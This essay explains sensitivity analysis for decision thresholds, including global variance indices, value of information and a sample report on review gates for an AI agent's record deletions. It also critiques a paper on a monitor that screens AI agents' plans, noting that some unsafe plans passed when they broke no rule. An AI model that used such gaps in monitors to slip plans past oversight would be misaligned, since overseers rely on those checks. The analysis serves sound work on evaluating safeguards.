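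Flip points are easiest to discuss in familiar terms. The loan-approval job's resilience score assumes that the bank could manage for 24 hours without the system. Under the paper's formula, the job would fail the gate if the bank could manage for only about six. Branch managers can say whether six hours is realistic, even if they have no opinion on whether 0.61 is too close to 0.70.

Break-even values also help when a benefit can't be priced. HM Treasury suggests calculating how much the benefit would have to be worth for the project to break even, and then explaining whether that value is likely. It also tells officials not to reject a proposal just because its benefit-cost ratio is below a set number, since the ratio leaves out anything that couldn't be priced.

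### Changing several inputs at once

The flip points so far come from changing one number with the others fixed, which can miss changes that matter only in combination. The architecture review has the narrowest margin in the Santander table, at 0.10. Its know-how score depends partly on analysts' judgements, and Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured how closely two analysts would agree. A second analyst might rate the job one point lower on need for expert judgement and one point higher on documentation, both on five-point scales, and call the impact of an error "high" instead of "critical". By the paper's formula, these changes lower the score by about 0.04, 0.03 and 0.05. The job still fails the gate after any one or two of them, but all three together lower its score to 0.68, and it passes.

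Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, gave a geometric argument against changing one input at a time. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) explain it with a cube in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*. Each side of the cube is the range of one input, and the central estimates are in the middle. An analyst who moves one input at a time can reach the centre of each face but never a corner, where several inputs are extreme at once. All the points the analyst tests lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half the cube, but with ten inputs, the ten-dimensional sphere fills only 0.25% of the ten-dimensional cube.

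Untested combinations of inputs can matter for a gate. If the result were a simple sum, the analyst could add up the separate effects, but a gate turns that sum into a yes or a no. As the architecture review shows, the answer may change only when several inputs are near the extremes of their ranges at once.

When inputs multiply or divide each other, even the size of the result can be misleading. For example, the break-even probability is p* = C/(eL). Suppose that for records without a backup, the review cost C could range from $10 to $40, the loss L from $2,000 to $50,000, and the share of errors caught, e, from 0.5 to 0.95. With central values of $20, $10,000 and 0.9, p* is 0.22%.

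| Inputs changed | Lowest p* | Highest p* |
|---|---|---|
| C only | 0.11% | 0.44% |
| L only | 0.04% | 1.1% |
| e only | 0.21% | 0.40% |
| All three | 0.02% | 4% |

Changing one input at a time suggests that the highest plausible threshold is 25 times the lowest. The true figure is 190 times.

Analysts still usually test sensitivity by changing one input at a time. In *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, Kozlova and Yeomans (2026) reviewed 131 papers that value the freedom to delay or alter an investment. Two thirds used this approach, and only four varied all the inputs together and traced the results back to each one. This is partly for convenience, because the cause of any change is obvious when only one input has moved. Saltelli and colleagues suggest another reason: an honest analysis may produce a range too wide to please whoever asked for it. Analysts may then be tempted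 to narrow the input ranges, so a report should include the source of each one.

### How much each input contributes

An analyst who has varied everything together can work out how much of the spread in the result comes from each input. The usual measure is the first-order index,

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y),

where Y is the result and Xᵢ is one input. To calculate it, the analyst runs the model many times with random values for every input. For each value of Xᵢ, the analyst averages Y over all the other inputs, then measures how much those averages vary. An index of 0.7 means that learning the true value of Xᵢ would remove 70% of the variance in Y on average.

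The total index also counts the input's interactions with the others:

Tᵢ = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs except Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

For the deletion threshold, assume that the three inputs are independent and that each is as likely to fall between $10 and $20, say, as between $20 and $40, so that equal ratios are equally likely. The indices are then:

| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
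| Loss from a wrong deletion (L) | 69% | 82% |
| Cost of a review (C) | 14% | 26% |
| Share of errors caught (e) | 3% | 6% |

The first-order indices add up to 86%, and interactions account for the other 14%. The total indices add up to more than 100% because each interaction counts towards every input involved in it.

These percentages depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. If the managers narrowed L to between $5,000 and $20,000, its first-order index would fall from 69% to 41%, the same as C's. A high index therefore shows that an input is both influential and poorly known, but an overconfident manager can make the index too low by setting the range too narrow.

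A laptop can calculate the indices for a formula as short as this one in seconds. Large simulations are harder, and *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) rates the computational demands of variance-based methods as high and those of the Morris method as medium. The Morris method changes one input at a time but repeats this from many starting points, so it can detect interactions and help an analyst discard inputs that hardly matter.

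### Rerunning the decision under every defensible choice

Variance is an awkward measure for a gate, because a large change in the threshold may leave the decision the same and a small one may reverse it. Kozlova and Yeomans describe an alternative called Monte Carlo filtering, which suits yes-or-no results. The analyst groups the runs by decision and checks which inputs differ between the groups.

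The same idea works for choices that can't be expressed as a range, such as which prior to use. Suppose the firm is deciding whether to review a typical deletion that has no backup. Its earlier estimates of the error rate were 0.125%, 0.25% and 0.44%, depending on the prior and on whether it counted the other company's record. Combining these with three values each for L, C and e gives 81 versions of the calculation, and review is worthwhile in 40 of them.

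| Input | Versions favouring review at its lowest value, of 27 | At its middle value | At its highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from a wrong deletion | 0 | 14 | 26 |
| Error rate | 10 | 14 | 16 |
| Cost of a review | 17 | 14 | 9 |
| Share of errors caught | 11 | 14 | 15 |

The result of 40 out of 81 shows that reasonable people could disagree about whether review is worthwhile, but it isn't a probability, because the firm could change it by adding more high or low values to the list. Most of the disagreement would be about the loss. At $2,000, no combination of the other values in the table justifies a review, while at $50,000 almost every combination does. Schultz and colleagues presented their Texas thresholds similarly, showing that the tolerance alone could change the number of past red lights from 1 to 28.

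Algebra can sometimes cover every version at once. The best part of the Santander analysis proves that no choice of weights could stop the bank from automating invoice entry, because the job's highest risk score is 0.23 and a weighted average of its scores can't exceed that.

A report should list what the analyst held fixed, so that readers don't mistake the tested range for the whole uncertainty. Saltelli (2019) points out that every uncertain input is an assumption and that analysts can test only some of their assumptions. All 81 versions, for instance, assume that the firm noticed every mistake in its log.

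### What to measure next

Knowing which input matters most is useful if the firm can measure it. The value of information is how much the firm could expect to reduce its costs by learning an input's true value before deciding.

Suppose that the three values of each input in the 81 versions are equally likely. On average, a review costs $23.33 and prevents $43.75 of loss, so without more information the firm should review every deletion that has no backup. Now suppose it could learn the true value of L first:

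- If L is $2,000, a review prevents only $4.23 of loss, so skipping it saves $19.10.
- If L is $10,000, a review prevents $21.17, so skipping it saves $2.16.
- If L is $50,000, the firm should review as planned and saves nothing.

The average saving is about $7.09 per deletion, or $142,000 a year if none of the firm's 20,000 deletions had a backup. By the same method, learning the error rate is worth about $1.05 per deletion, or $21,000 a year. Learning C or e alone is worth nothing, because no value in either range would change the decision while the other inputs stay at their averages. C still affects the threshold, with a total index of 26%.

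These figures are upper limits, since real measurements leave some doubt. The firm can still use them to avoid collecting the wrong data. Checking 1,500 past deletions at $20 each would cost $30,000, which is more than the firm would gain in a year from knowing the error rate perfectly. It would be better to start by rebuilding a few records by hand and asking customers what a missing record would cost them.

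### When no threshold seems to matter

A decision can also look insensitive because the data contain no cases near the threshold, as with the four Santander jobs. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *NEXUS* with a monitor that checks an AI agent's plan before the agent carries it out. The monitor applies fixed rules, such as a ban on using a tool without permission, and a statistical model gives the plan a risk score from 0 to 1. If the plan breaks exactly one critical rule, the monitor blocks it when the score is at least 0.75 and otherwise asks the user to confirm. If the plan breaks no rule, the monitor asks for confirmation when the score is at least 0.70.

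Hossain and colleagues also tried much lower thresholds of 0.30 and 0.10. They report an identical F1, a measure that combines the share of unsafe plans caught with the share of alarms that were correct, though their appendix gives slightly different values of 0.953 for the lower thresholds and 0.949 for the higher ones. They then tried 25 combinations of penalties for missed harms and false alarms, and all of them led to thresholds of 0.75 and 0.70. They conclude that operators can adjust the thresholds without compromising safety.

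The test doesn't support such a general conclusion. The rules caught the same 94% of unsafe plans at every threshold, so the score had almost no influence on which plans the monitor stopped. The score matters when an unsafe plan breaks no rule, because only the second threshold can then flag it. On a harder set of 200 plans, written without reference to the wording of the rules, the monitor allowed six of the 71 plans it should have blocked. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the best thresholds would depend on the costs if the data included more plans of middling risk.

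F1 also counts asking the user as equal to blocking the plan. The thresholds did affect which of the two the gate chose, and the share of plans that received the right response ranged from 59% to 67%. This choice could matter in practice, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

The evidence for 0.75 and 0.70 is also thin. They produced the right response for 66.7% of plans, compared with 65.1% for the lower thresholds. These percentages match 42 and 41 plans out of 63, so the difference may be a single plan. The paper's training, validation and test sets total 491 plans, but the benchmark has only 428, so some plans must be in more than one set.

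A developer can guard against this false reassurance by reporting how many cases would receive a different response under each candidate threshold. If few or no cases would change, the data can't help the developer choose between the candidates.

Insensitivity can also be built into the test. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, describe a system that decides which tools an AI agent can see. It chooses the route to a goal that minimizes the number of steps plus λ times a risk penalty. λ reflects the operator's appetite for risk, and a high-risk tool has a penalty of 4. They report that penalties of 3 and 5 give the same results if λ changes to compensate, which must be true because only the product of λ and the penalty affects the choice. The useful flip point is the product at which the system starts to prefer a longer but safer route. In their tests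 this was between 2 and 4, with λ between 0.5 and 1.

Iyer and Babu are right that the high-risk penalty of 4 isn't important in itself, and they keep the risk scale separate from the operator's appetite for risk, which makes the value judgement easy to find. Their explanation for choosing 4 is less convincing. They call it the smallest whole number that makes one high-risk step outweigh two medium-risk steps, but each medium-risk step has a penalty of 1, so 3 would be enough.

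### A filled-in report for the deletion example

A short report can give readers everything they need to challenge a threshold. The first part is a table that lists each input and labels it as measured (from the firm's own records), borrowed (from another setting), elicited (from people's estimates) or chosen. The last column gives the value of that input at which reviewing a typical deletion stops being worthwhile if the other inputs stay the same.

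| Input | Value | Range | Source | Flip point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a review | $20 | $10–$40 | Measured: payroll and timed reviews | Above $22 |
| Loss from a wrong deletion, no backup | $10,000 | $2,000–$50,000 | Elicited: managers' estimates | Below $8,900 |
| Share of errors caught | 90% | 50–95% | Borrowed: another company's test | Below 80% |
| Typical error rate | 0.25% | 0.125–0.44% | Measured: none wrong in 400. Chosen: uniform prior | Below 0.22% |

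The second part records the decision.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Gate | A person reviews any deletion without a backup that scores 0.22% or more |
| Plausible range of the threshold | 0.02% to 4% |
| Defensible versions that favour reviewing a typical deletion | 40 of 81 |
| Tolerance | One unrecoverable loss in five years |
| Who chose the tolerance | The firm's managers, without asking customers |
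| Condition for meeting the tolerance | No more than 800 deletions a year without a backup, all of them reviewed |
| Held fixed | Scores are accurate, mistakes are independent and the log missed none |
| Next measurement | The loss from a wrong deletion |
| Approved | Head of operations, 1 December 2026 |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, or sooner after a wrong deletion or a change to the agent, its permissions or the records it handles |

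All four flip points are within about 12% of the values used, while the ranges are much wider. The case for reviewing a typical deletion is therefore weak, which a reader couldn't tell from the threshold alone.

The report also lets a reader challenge its assumptions. The range for the share of errors caught starts at 50%, but Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. If the firm's reviewers also caught only about 17%, the threshold would be 1.2%. Measuring their performance seemed worthless in the earlier calculation only because the range excluded rates this low.

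The entry on tolerance shows a problem that no threshold can solve. If 0.25% of deletions are wrong and reviewers miss a tenth of the errors, one reviewed deletion in 4,000 permanently destroys a record. The managers will accept only 0.2 such losses a year, so the firm can make only 800 deletions a year without a backup. The other 19,200 deletions need backups, and this calculation assumes that those backups never fail.

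Naming the people who chose the tolerance makes the number less likely to become a convention that nobody remembers choosing, as "one in a million" did. Parisel would also treat any later change to a threshold as a new policy decision instead of an automatic update. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues want a dated signature on every change, because a bank could otherwise adjust the settings until the protocol allowed the savings it wanted.

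Customers may need more than the report. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that a person who learns only that their risk score was 0.73 can't check the score or produce evidence against it. Stewart proposes letting people resubmit their case with altered facts to see whether the decision changes. This doesn't require the company to reveal how its system works. In a survey of 168 legal cases about decisions made by algorithms, people with at least some access to the evidence won 101 of their 109 finished cases, while those with none won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that people may obtain evidence more often in stronger cases, so the figures don't show that access causes success. In the deletion example, a customer whose accounts the firm had merged could ask whether the same request would have gone to a reviewer if the accounts had been separate.

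The review date should come before the decision is likely to change. In one example of the Santander protocol's risk projections, exposure to regulators starts at 0.62 and rises by 0.05 a year, so it would reach the 0.70 gate after about 19 months. But the protocol projects only one, three and five years ahead, so it schedules the compulsory review for year three, more than a year too late. Its routine quarterly checks might catch the change sooner. The deletion firm chose 1 March because its managers expect to have better figures for the loss by then, and a loss below $8,900 would reverse the decision.
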